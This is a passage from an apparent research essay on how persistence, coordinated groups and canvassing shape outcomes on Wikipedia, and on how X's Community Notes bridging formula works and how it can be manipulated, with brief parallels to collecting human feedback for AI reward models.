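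An editor who loses can also open another request on the same question. Other editors frown on this if it comes soon after the first, but Wikipedia generally permits it because consensus can change. A permanent ban on reopening questions would stop editors from repeating requests until their opponents give up, but it would also prevent them from correcting mistaken decisions.

### Regulars and early votes in deletion debates

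Debates over whether to delete an article provide another test, because they usually end in a clear decision. Editors state their views publicly for about a week, then an administrator reviews and closes the discussion. Geiger and Ford (2011) found in *Participation in Wikipedia's Article Deletion Processes* that a relatively small number of long-standing users dominated the process.

Some editors generally want to keep articles and others generally want to delete them. Earlier research cited in *Survival of the Notable* (2024) found that the mix of these groups in a debate strongly predicted its outcome. This could be because regulars get their way by taking part more often. It could also be because editors choose which debates to join, and those who like to keep articles are drawn to the ones that deserve keeping.

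*Analyzing Wikipedia Deletion Debates with a Group Decision-Making Forecast Model* (Mayfield and Black, 2019) showed that software can accurately forecast the outcomes of deletion debates. The same researchers assembled more than 400,000 debates for *Stance Classification, Outcome Prediction, and Impact Assessment* (2019). Forecasts can be accurate whether the editors who close debates follow the better arguments or the larger group, so accuracy doesn't show which they follow.

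Because the votes are public, the first few could also sway the rest. The closest evidence comes from a different kind of vote, on whether to promote an editor to administrator. *Governance in Social Media* (2010) reports that the first few votes strongly predicted whether a candidate succeeded. Later voters may have followed the early ones, or good candidates may have attracted support from the start.

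To look for herding, the researchers compared elections that had the same numbers of early votes for and against, cast in different orders. If an opening run of agreement made later voters conform, candidates whose supporters voted first should have done better. With a few exceptions, they found no strong evidence that the order mattered. This counts against the idea that the first two or three voters can start a cascade. It doesn't rule out voters responding to the running total, which is the same in any order. People may also behave differently when they are judging an article rather than a colleague.

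### When the losing side leaves

The strongest evidence that persistence matters comes from the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson, who tracked the introductions to 63 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and extremism from 2001 to 2020. He rated each version on a five-point scale, from treating a fringe view as normal to stating outright that it is wrong. The articles moved towards rejecting fringe views, and none moved the other way. For example, early versions of the homeopathy article reported what advocates and critics said, but by 2020 its first line described homeopathy as pseudoscientific.

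Steinsson's explanation starts with Wikipedia's ambiguous requirement of a "neutral point of view". Some editors took this to mean describing both sides of a controversy. Others thought it meant giving views the weight they have in reliable sources, and stating well-supported findings as fact. The second group won important early disputes, including two decided by arbitration in 2005 and 2006. Its members also helped write guidelines on sources and fringe theories, which they could cite in later arguments.

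Some members of the losing camp broke the emerging rules and were banned, some left or edited less, and some adapted. Each departure left those who remained with fewer allies and less experience on their side, which made the next dispute harder for them. Steinsson also tracked people who had voted in heated site-wide debates about fringe subjects. Those on the more permissive side later left at a higher rate, so the pattern extended beyond the 63 articles.

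Small differences in departure rates can have large effects over time. Suppose two camps start with 100 editors each, nobody changes their mind and nobody new joins. If one camp loses 10% of its members a year and the other loses 20%, after ten years about 35 remain in the first and 11 in the second. The first camp then outnumbers the second by more than three to one.

Such losses are especially important on Wikipedia because it relies on consensus, so a large enough minority can block a change. Editors had argued for years about whether to trust the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper. By 2017, many of those who had blocked similar proposals had left, and editors voted to ban the paper as a source for statements of fact. Over the next four years, they restricted 38 more sources.

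Steinsson considers other causes, such as the political events of 2016 and the arrival of editors with different views. He argues that the shift began well before 2016, that individual editors mostly kept their positions, and that newcomers had to adapt to rules that veterans enforced. The timing and the departures fit his account well. But he chose the 63 articles as representative cases rather than at random, so they can't show how far Wikipedia as a whole changed. A historical study also can't determine exactly how much of the change was due to editors leaving.

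It also isn't clear that the winning camp prevailed "whatever the merits", as the definition of persistence requires. On homeopathy, it had much better evidence, and its victory made the article more accurate. The history does show that a temporary advantage can become permanent when the losers leave, and a camp with worse evidence could win this way too. The Croatian Wikipedia had the same core rules, but it came to lend credence to pseudohistory.

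A project that collects AI feedback over several rounds could drift in the same way. If raters quit after being repeatedly overruled, agreement among the rest will rise even though nobody has been persuaded.

### Politically mixed groups of editors

Politically mixed groups of editors can produce good articles, which suggests that factions don't always drive out their rivals. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) examined about 230,000 articles on politics, social issues and science in the English Wikipedia. Articles with a balance of left-leaning and right-leaning editors tended to have higher quality scores than articles by more uniform groups, and the association was strongest for politics.

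The researchers estimated each editor's politics on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on how much text the editor had contributed to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism. This is a rough measure, since people also edit articles about ideas they oppose. Among only 28 survey respondents, it had a correlation of 0.35 with the party they said they supported. The researchers measured a group's polarisation as the variance of its members' scores.

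For political articles, a one-unit rise in polarisation, measured as the variance of editors' scores, multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by about 18.6, after adjustment for factors such as length and number of edits. One unit is the difference between a group of editors with identical scores and one split evenly between the two extremes, whereas the variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the regression used the unscaled variance, as the paper's wording suggests, a rise of 0.04 would increase the odds by about 12%. The effects were much smaller for articles on social issues and science.

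Quality here means a rating by a machine-learning model, from "stub" for the most basic articles to "featured article" for the best. The model learned from ratings by Wikipedia's editors and matched them exactly 62.9% of the time. The rating reflects whether an article looks thorough and well made, but does not directly measure whether it is true or politically neutral.

The talk pages suggest how disagreement could help. Polarised groups argued at greater length but with less abuse, kept to a narrower range of topics, and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. Shi and colleagues think this pressure made articles more robust. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) uses the same reasoning to explain why political divisions among the editors of the Serbian Wikipedia may have been an asset.

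Selection could also explain the result. People who can work with political opponents may be better editors in general, and the researchers acknowledge that randomly assembled groups might not do as well. Editors who found the arguments unbearable may also have left before contributing much. In the survey, some respondents described lone editors who were banned after challenging a like-minded group. Balanced groups argued more calmly, which suggests that an outnumbered side needs both permission to speak and enough allies to stay in the discussion.

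## Organised groups on Wikipedia

The editors in Steinsson's study were a loose camp that gradually outlasted its rivals. A tighter group can win faster if it controls the accounts with power over other editors, as one did on Croatian Wikipedia from about 2011 to 2020. On English Wikipedia, groups on both sides of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict had no such control, and some tried to influence articles by recruiting supporters.

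### The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia

Each language edition writes most of its own rules and chooses its own administrators, who can block other editors and delete or lock pages. Bureaucrats appoint the administrators. Checkusers can see technical data, such as IP addresses, that help expose sockpuppets, the extra accounts one person uses to pose as several people. Anyone who controls all these roles can remove opponents, promote allies and prevent investigations into cheating.

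Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill interviewed 15 people involved with Wikipedia for *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*. According to the interviewees, Croatian Wikipedia's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. For a time, one of them was practically the only active bureaucrat. Another set up private channels on Discord and Telegram and installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, one of whom eventually fabricated technical data. The group agreed its positions in private and presented them on the site as settled.

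The group could also decide who took part in a dispute, with administrators gaming the procedures they were responsible for enforcing. One interviewee recalled that an administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias and cited a policy against hate speech. Another said that administrators repeatedly deleted edits on LGBT subjects because of supposed faults in language or style. Members of the group also used sockpuppets to rig elections for administrator posts.

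The article on Jasenovac shows the effect on content. Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the Croatian fascists who governed a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. From 2017 to 2020, Croatian Wikipedia called it a "collection and labor camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. The Croatian article also gave Holocaust deniers' low death tolls the same weight as historians' estimates. Unlike the winning side in the homeopathy dispute, this coalition won with much worse evidence than its opponents had.

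Complaints began in about 2007. By 2013 they had reached the Croatian press and Meta-Wiki, a site where volunteers from all the language editions discuss shared business, but the group stayed in power for years afterwards. As Smallbones reported in *Croatian Wikipedia*, an article in the volunteer newspaper *The Signpost*, participants in a Meta-Wiki discussion banned the group's leader, known as Kubura, from all Wikimedia projects in November 2020. Other members lost their posts at around the same time. The group could not control who voted on Meta-Wiki, because its power to block people applied only to Croatian Wikipedia.

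The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that oversees Wikipedia, published an outside expert's assessment in June 2021. By then, volunteers had done most of the work of removing the group. The expert wrote of the "evident failure" of discussions on Meta-Wiki to fix the problem, and recommended that the Croatian edition choose its administrators jointly with related editions and consider merging with them.

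### Comparing Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia

Kharazian and her colleagues call this kind of takeover governance capture, meaning that a group gains control of how a community makes rules, settles disputes and holds its officials to account. The idea comes from research on state capture, in which private interests gain control of a government's basic rules.

Croatian and Serbian are closely related languages, and their Wikipedias use the same software and faced similar nationalist pressures. The researchers wanted to know why such a group had taken over the Croatian edition but apparently not the Serbian one. Of the 15 people they interviewed, five worked mainly on the Croatian edition, four worked mainly on the Serbian edition, one edited the English edition, and five worked across several editions. Based on the interviews, the researchers proposed that capture is more likely when a project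 is valuable to control, when outsiders find it hard to reach senior posts, and when personal relationships matter more than formal rules.

| | Croatian Wikipedia | Serbian Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Value as a target | Readers on about 4 million devices a month; nationalist stories appeal to many of them | The same |
| Access to senior posts | Through personal ties to the ruling administrators | In the early years, a month of editing was enough to become an administrator and two months to become a bureaucrat |
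| Formal rules | No procedure for removing administrators as late as June 2021, and no blocking policy | Rules for appointing and removing administrators, a minimum account age of three months for voters, and a detailed blocking policy |

An edition's value as a target could explain why nobody captured the smaller Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, but it can't explain the difference between the Croatian and Serbian ones. The researchers attribute that difference to open access and formal rules. They expect the risk to be highest for a valuable project that lacks both, and intermediate for one that has only one.

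The main objection is that the comparison rests on a single captured project. The Croatian edition lacked both open access and formal rules, and the Serbian edition had both, so the interviews can't show whether either alone would have prevented the takeover. Other differences, such as size, could matter too. Serbian has about 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian 4.9 million, and the Serbian edition averaged 318 active editors a month to the Croatian edition's 181. The takeover caused part of the gap in editors, since several interviewees said the hostile atmosphere drove editors away.

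It is also hard to tell whether the rules contributed to the takeover or resulted from it. The researchers examined the Croatian page on administrators as it stood in June 2021, after a decade in which the people in charge had no reason to write a procedure for removing themselves. The interviewees knew the outcome, which may have affected their memories of how the takeover began, and two former administrators with key roles in it did not reply to the researchers. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may not apply to other communities.

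Other editions could provide a better test. On Azerbaijani Wikipedia, editors complained of abusive blocks, sockpuppets and decisions made in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups. On the Chinese edition, the Foundation banned seven users from mainland China in 2021. Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) quotes a Foundation official's warning that outside groups could exploit trusted insiders, a danger absent from the Croatian case. Researchers could rate such editions on their access and rules in the early years, then check whether the ratings predict which editions a group later captured.

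### The 2026 bans on Serbian Wikipedia

On 30 March 2026, the Foundation banned at least six Serbian Wikipedia editors, including administrators, from all its projects. The bans could mean that the Serbian edition was captured after all, but the Foundation gave no public reasons, as is its normal practice. In *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier cite an experienced Serbian editor who said anonymously that the six had no apparent connection. The editor said they included supporters and opponents of the Serbian government, and that some had shown little interest in politics.

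If that account is right, we can infer little about capture from the bans. However, it comes from one anonymous source. In 2024 and 2025, two Serbian magazines had also reported nationalist or pro-government bias in the edition's articles, and the Foundation's 2021 assessment had already described the edition as susceptible to nationalist bias. Even widespread bias would not amount to governance capture, which requires control over how the community settles disputes.

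Evidence that the banned editors had jointly controlled disputes would weaken the comparison more, because it would suggest that early openness and formal rules had delayed capture rather than prevented it. The interviews took place in 2022, and by spring 2026 the Serbian edition had only ten active administrators for more than 704,000 articles. A community with so few administrators may struggle to enforce even good rules. For now, the bans make Serbian Wikipedia a less certain example of resistance, but they don't show that it was captured.

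### Recruiting supporters for disputes about Israel and Palestine

English Wikipedia has hundreds of active administrators and well-established procedures for removing them, which makes a takeover like the one on Croatian Wikipedia much harder. But a group can still sway a particular discussion by canvassing, which means notifying selected editors to influence the result. Editors can post a neutral notice on a public page, but they are not allowed to privately ask ten sympathetic editors to vote against a proposal, because the editor who closes the discussion may mistake the recruits for people who arrived independently.

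The Arbitration Committee, a panel of up to 15 volunteers elected by other editors, deals with the most serious cases. It can ban an editor from one subject (a topic ban) or from the whole encyclopedia (a site ban). It judges editors' behaviour and leaves article content to the community. In a full case, editors submit evidence and discuss possible remedies before the arbitrators vote. According to *Palestine-Israel articles 5* (Bri, 2024), the evidence in the case the committee decided in January 2025 included an analysis of 12 long discussions about the article on Zionism.

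Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee had already acted against canvassing on both sides. In January 2024, it passed six motions on canvassing in this topic area, and early that year it banned three editors involved in a pro-Israel campaign. In December 2024, it banned two pro-Palestinian editors and restricted three others. According to The Jerusalem Post, the committee found that editors had made changes after receiving requests outside Wikipedia and had encouraged others to get around a rule on minimum experience.

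The January 2025 decision gave eight editors indefinite topic bans. The press labelled six of them pro-Palestinian and two pro-Israel. Their misconduct included repeatedly undoing other people's changes, closing debates unilaterally, insulting others personally and misrepresenting sources, according to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*. The arbitrators also voted 8–6 against immediately banning AndreJustAndre, a pro-Israel editor, from the whole site, as Bri (2025) reported in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*. They instead imposed a suspended ban, which a complaint within 12 months could bring into effect, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025).

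Three months later, the committee banned two more editors from the site for misconduct outside Wikipedia. It had reviewed a 244-page dossier about a Wikipedia channel that the group Tech for Palestine ran on Discord. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) describes the decision, which some Wikipedia editors called toothless. The newspaper had published the dossier. The committee found misconduct by two people, but that doesn't establish everything the dossier alleged about the group.

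The same caution applies to reports of the 2026 rulings, many of which come from outlets with a strong position on the conflict. JNS's *Wikipedia banning two anti-Israel editors a ‘significant step,’ expert says* reports that in January the committee voted 7–5 to ban Iskandar323 from the site for repeatedly breaching a topic ban. Pirate Wires describes that vote as unanimous. In April, the committee banned another editor, M.Bitton, by 12 votes to none. "Anti-Israel" is the news agency's description of the two editors. The arbitrator it quotes called M.Bitton's conduct "deeply corrosive to the collaborative environment". JNS's *Wikipedia bans anti-Israel editor from editing articles on Israeli-Palestinian conflict* reports that administrators enforcing the committee's rulings gave TarnishedPath an indefinite topic ban in 2026.

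The known sanctions since late 2024 have fallen more heavily on pro-Palestinian editors. This could be because more of them broke the rules, more of them were active in the topic area, or outside groups collected more evidence against them. The number of bans alone is not enough to determine which side behaved worse or whether the committee was biased.

### The experience threshold and the balanced editing restriction

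Only editors with at least 500 edits and accounts at least 30 days old can normally edit articles about the conflict. Wikipedia calls this the extended-confirmed restriction. It existed before the December 2024 ruling, which punished editors for helping others to game it, although The Times of Israel presented it as new in 2025.

The threshold makes it harder to bring in new accounts. A campaign that wants 20 newcomers to join a discussion needs each of them to make 500 edits first, or 10,000 in total. But the edits can be trivial. A recruit who spends one minute on each can finish in a little over eight hours, spread over a month. The threshold also doesn't stop coordination among people who have already passed it. The editors named in the 2026 bans had each made tens of thousands of edits.

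A threshold can therefore protect whichever side already has more experienced editors. It keeps out a sudden influx of recruits, but also sincere newcomers who might have balanced an existing group. Serbian Wikipedia's rule that voters need accounts at least three months old involves a similar trade-off, though it applies to administrator elections rather than editing.

Since January 2025, a single administrator has been able to place an editor who focuses disproportionately on the conflict under a "balanced editing restriction", without having to show that the editor broke a conduct rule. In any 30-day period, no more than a third of the restricted editor's edits to articles, drafts and their discussion pages can be to pages about the conflict.

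This restriction addresses persistence more directly than a ban does, because it reduces how much one person can dominate a topic while still letting them contribute. Its weakness is that all edits count equally. An editor could correct 200 spelling mistakes in football articles and then make 100 edits about Gaza. The restriction would still take up some of the editor's time, but it would not necessarily broaden their interests.

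Formal discussions in this area also have a limit of 1,000 words per editor. In late 2025, editors asked whether someone who had reached the limit could cross out earlier comments and continue writing. Two arbitrators replied on Wikipedia's arbitration requests page that doing so to free up words was gaming the limit, but retracting a genuine mistake was not. Telling the two apart requires judging the editor's motive, so even a numerical limit leaves administrators some discretion.

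### Correcting what a coalition has already changed

Banning members of a coalition stops them from swaying later discussions, but doesn't reverse the results of earlier ones. Suppose ten editors want to add a disputed sentence to an article and ten oppose it, with equally good arguments. There is no consensus, so the sentence stays out. An organiser then recruits ten more supporters by email, the vote becomes 20 to 10, and the sentence goes in. A year later, the committee bans all ten recruits. The remaining editors are again split ten to ten, but the sentence is now part of the existing text, so it stays unless there is a consensus to remove it.

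Other editors can ask for a review of the original result, and a reviewer who knows about the canvassing can discount the recruits' votes. But somebody has to identify each affected discussion and request a review. Private messages are hard to find, and by the time the evidence emerges, the disputed wording may have spread to other articles.

Shlomit Lir, a researcher at the University of Haifa, made a similar point about the 2026 bans, telling JNS that most of the banned editors' biased changes were already embedded in articles and that many remained. Lir also alleged that a network of nearly 100 editors had worked in similar ways. These are Lir's assessments, not the committee's findings, and they depend on judgments about which changes were biased. Still, a ban on pro-Israel editors also leaves their text in place.

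The Croatian case shows that a community can repair the damage. Removing the group made it possible to correct articles, but volunteers had to do so page by page. By mid-2021, editors were rewriting articles and some who had left were coming back. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues that the new administrators welcomed an article on minority languages that would have been impossible under the old ones. But a new administrator said that fighting vandalism left too little time to write the rules the project needed.

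An AI developer that records who made each judgment could correct the result more systematically, by deleting a coalition's judgments and retraining the reward model on the rest. Wikipedia can't do the same with a disputed article, because other editors have revised and built on the coalition's text. The developer would still need to detect the coalition, and deleting its judgments would not recover those that honest raters would have made if they hadn't left.

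Wikipedia could instead let arbitrators rule on content. The committee moved slightly in this direction in a 2023 case about the history of Jews in Poland, when it treated the manipulation of sources as misconduct and tightened the rules on which sources editors could use. Such rules affect what articles contain without requiring arbitrators to choose the wording. If arbitrators did choose the wording, they could reverse a coalition's victory, but coalitions would have more reason to target the committee, and its members would need expertise in every subject they judged.

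Spanish Wikipedia's former arbitration committee could hear disputes over content as well as conduct. *Evaluating arbitration and conflict resolution mechanisms in the Spanish Wikipedia* (Sefidari and Ortega, 2014) examines all 89 cases from the committee's two years of activity. Every member was an administrator, and administrators were parties to 78% of the cases. The committee dismissed 62 of the 69 cases brought by other editors but accepted 44% of those brought by administrators. Sefidari and Ortega suspect that a more varied committee would have accepted more cases, though many of the dismissed complaints may have been weak or outside the committee's role. Attempts at reform failed, and the community dissolved the committee in 2009.

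## Community Notes and agreement across political divides

On Wikipedia, a group can make its view look like a consensus by recruiting enough supporters. Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, is designed to prevent this by giving little weight to support that comes from only one side. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X then uses a formula to choose which notes everyone sees below the post. In 2024, for example, a note appeared under an influencer's claim that Hurricane Milton was a "manufactured weather event".

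Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. It originally used majority rule. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) dates the switch to bridging to March 2022. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced or tested similar systems.

### How the formula separates helpfulness from viewpoint

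The model counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts every rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

Leniency is a rater's general tendency to approve of notes. The viewpoints are positions on a single scale, which the model infers from who has agreed with whom. The scale largely matches left and right, although nobody enters a party or an ideology. If a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their viewpoints is positive, which raises the predicted rating. A note's helpfulness is the approval that the other terms don't explain.

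Fitting the model means finding values that closely predict the actual ratings while staying small. The fit penalises large helpfulness values five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. When either could explain a note's support, the model therefore attributes most of that support to viewpoint.

According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note appears publicly only if it has a helpfulness score of at least 0.40, has a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and passes several further checks. A helpfulness score below −0.05 generally marks a note as not helpful. Most notes stay in between and are labeled "needs more ratings". A note's status can change for two weeks before X locks it.

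Suppose 80 people with a viewpoint of 0.5 rate a note helpful, and nobody from the other side rates it. A second note gets 40 helpful ratings, 20 from people at 0.5 and 20 from people at −0.5. The overall mean and each rater's leniency are both 0.17, the values that Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, use in their calculations. With the penalties that Laprevotte reports, and the raters' own values held fixed, the fit gives these results:

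| | 80 raters from one side | 20 raters from each side |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Rater leniency | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Note helpfulness | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Rater viewpoint × note viewpoint | 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 | ±0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Predicted rating | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Meets both thresholds? | No | Yes |

The first note has twice as many supporters but fails both thresholds. Its ratings are consistent with either a good note or one that merely suits a particular side, and the penalties favor the second explanation. Its helpfulness would stay below 0.30 however many more supporters with the same viewpoint rated it, but twenty helpful ratings from the other side would raise it to 0.58.

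The penalty on helpfulness also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte compares it to starting every note with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. A note with ten real ratings needs an average 0.76 above what the other terms predict, compared with 0.47 for a note with 50.

### The accuracy of crowds and published notes

Politically balanced crowds can judge news roughly as well as professionals, at least when researchers assemble the crowd. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The 1,128 Americans recruited online each rated 20 of the articles after reading only the headline and opening lines.

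The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. When participants could see the publisher's name, the average rating of eight participants had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower. With 22 participants, the correlation was 0.66. The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than the ratings of any one fact-checker.

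A crowd of 26 people who saw the publisher's name rated a true article above one that was not true 86% of the time, taking the fact-checkers' majority verdict as the standard. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed. It was between 74% and 78% for articles on which they disagreed, but the majority verdict is itself a doubtful standard for those articles.

These participants rated the articles they were given, and the researchers simply averaged their answers. Contributors on X choose what to rate, and earlier research cited by Laprevotte found that they disproportionately pick content they disagree with. The study is therefore better evidence for balanced crowds in general than for X's system.

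Medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate, according to earlier research cited in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). Although vaccines are politically divisive, notes about them can usually cite an authoritative source. The figure may not hold for subjects where notes often can't, such as the effects of a candidate's tax plan.

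Published notes also seem to slow the spread of misleading posts, especially when they appear early. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, cites a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reduction of about 50% for notes attached within 12 hours and less than 10% for notes attached after about 48 hours.

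### Few notes, and many of them late

The system's designers preferred missing good notes to publishing bad ones. The original Birdwatch paper, quoted in *Community Notes by X*, explains that they "particularly value precision" because low-quality notes could harm the community and the company's reputation.

Few notes win the required agreement across political divides, and those that do often appear late. Arjmandi-Lari and her colleagues found that only 9.4% of notes written from January 2024 to June 2026 had helpful status, and that the share had been broadly falling since May 2024. Laprevotte puts the average delay between a post and its published note at 26 hours. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, found a median delay of 15.6 hours for English-language posts between March 2024 and March 2025. Most of a post's viewers have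 already seen it by then.

Agreement is hardest to reach on some of the subjects where false claims matter most. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) reports a review of the 25 most-rated proposed notes about the 2024 US elections. The Institute's analysts judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two. The posts left without a published note included claims that the 2020 election was stolen. The sample is small, and the result depends on the analysts' own judgment.

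Political disagreement doesn't explain every missing note. The same analysts collected 50 widely viewed posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Only 10% had a visible note, which took a median of 46 hours to appear. About half of the remaining posts had a proposed note that never got enough helpful ratings, and the rest had no proposed note at all.

A note can also fail because it divides people along a line the model doesn't represent. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each rater and note two viewpoint values instead of one. The first value again matched the left-right divide. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding it improved predictions of ratings held out from the fit.

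Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that also barely divided raters on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most on that scale. This shows that "agreement across divides" depends on which divides the designers chose to measure. It doesn't prove that X was wrong to withhold the more divisive notes. Those notes had low helpfulness scores under both versions of the model, and some may have been worse.

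Other notes need only more ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met every main condition except the helpfulness threshold. About a third would pass it if later ratings resembled their existing ones. But 44.3% of the notes at least 180 days old got no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its evidence is at least as strong as the evidence behind five notes that X has published. The comparison covers eight measures, including support and opposition from each side, and the rule adds safeguards against notes that only just qualify. Applied to 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule would have published 35,945 that X did not. Among randomly sampled raters, the helpful share was 85.8% for these extra notes, compared with 90.8% for all of X's published notes. Adding the rule to X's existing system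 would make it harder for a few accounts to suppress a note, but easier for them to promote one.

### Simulations with honest and dishonest raters

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) used artificial notes because nobody knows the true helpfulness of every real note. They assigned each artificial note a true helpfulness and a viewpoint, simulated people's ratings, and ran X's published code on those ratings.

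In a small test where 2,000 simulated people each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. The main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and the patchy pattern of ratings found on X. Even with honest raters, the algorithm withheld about 30% to 40% of helpful notes in the mildest conditions. When raters varied greatly in leniency, it withheld more than 80%. The contrast with the small test suggests that missing ratings cause much of the loss.

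In the mildest conditions, the published notes were nearly as good, on average, as those a perfect algorithm would have chosen, so many of the notes published by mistake must have been just below the threshold.

Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who deliberately marked down notes they recognised as helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, every note the system published was unhelpful, even though these raters didn't coordinate.

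The cause was a filter meant to catch bad raters. It discards raters whose ratings match the final outcomes less than two-thirds of the time. This works while bad raters are rare, but once they reach about 12%, they start to determine the outcomes and the filter no longer removes them.

Bad raters who attacked only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress every note from that side, and they had almost no effect on the other side's notes. The attack was easier when honest raters were polarised and selective about which notes they rated. In the worst combination of these conditions, 5% bad raters were enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

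Arjmandi-Lari and her colleagues count about 605,000 people who write or rate notes on the real platform in a month, so twelve percent would be roughly 73,000 accounts. An attack on one note needs far fewer, because only a small fraction of contributors rate any particular note.

The simulations may also make the real system look weaker than it is. Truong and colleagues describe the core formula and the reliability filter, but X has added other defences. Selvam and colleagues list several:

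- X looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns, and can remove their ratings or recalculate scores without them.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. If a note then scores too low, it has to collect more ratings.
- It requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.
- It holds newly successful notes back for a short time to gather more ratings.

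Leaving out the most active raters directly limits persistence, which was also a risk with Taobao's few prolific jurors.

### Manufactured agreement

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Selvam and colleagues presented a study of whether a coordinated group could push a poor note over the threshold, rather than whether it could suppress a good one. Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes.

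Bridging makes Community Notes harder to manipulate than a simple vote count, since extra votes from one side have little effect. But the model estimates people's viewpoints only from their past ratings. Members of a group with a shared aim could therefore appear to usually disagree with each other, and the model would count their joint support as agreement across the divide.

The researchers used historical data, not live notes, to estimate how many added ratings would lift each note over the threshold. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median helpfulness score, fewer than ten added ratings could lift up to 10.7% over it. The figure was 7.0% under a more cautious assumption about which viewpoints the accounts adding ratings could imitate. None of the notes that already scored low enough to count as "not helpful" could be lifted with so few ratings.

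These figures apply to the core formula with its surrounding defences switched off, and they assume nobody else reacts. In practice, a newly visible note attracts more ratings, which could hide it again. So the study doesn't show that someone could succeed with one in ten weak notes on X today.

X introduced a further defence before the paper came out. It asks a random sample of contributors to rate notes and calculates a separate score from their ratings. If that score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, the note stays hidden. As with Taobao's random batches, a coalition can't choose which cases its members are asked to judge. If the sample included 1% of contributors, a coalition would need about 100 accounts for each one it wanted in the sample.

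The researchers also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. Laprevotte identifies the reverse problem: a mildly supportive rating can lower it. Both happen because the system estimates helpfulness and viewpoint together. They may be rare, but they make the system harder to defend to raters, who can't be sure whether a sincere vote will raise or lower a note's score.

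### Notes that disappear after publication

The clearest reports of manipulation on the live platform involve removing notes. Indicator, a news site, analysed five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election. The accounts negatively rated 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others linked to the Conservative Party. An unusually high share of these notes lost their helpful status.

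Five accounts may have been enough to push notes already close to the threshold below it. But notes about party politics are easily lost anyway, and some would probably have disappeared without those accounts' involvement. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts. It found that their objections were sometimes right and that they didn't always succeed.

Influencers can do something similar publicly. The one who blamed Hurricane Milton on weather manipulation asked more than 100,000 followers to vote down the note. De la Fuente and colleagues report that unhelpful ratings surged within an hour and the note disappeared. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers that made the same request about another note, which lost its status after about a day. Such appeals resemble canvassing on Wikipedia, but Community Notes has no closer to read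 the arguments and discount the recruited participants.

Notes often disappear even without a known campaign. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status. Notes about health or politics, and notes on posts by influential users, were the most likely to lose it.

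Publishing a note sharply increased the number of ratings it received and polarised them. Contributors whose past ratings resembled the author's gave more support, while those who usually disagreed with the author gave more negative ratings. The researchers estimate that this polarisation, especially the negative ratings, accounted for a substantial part of the disappearances.

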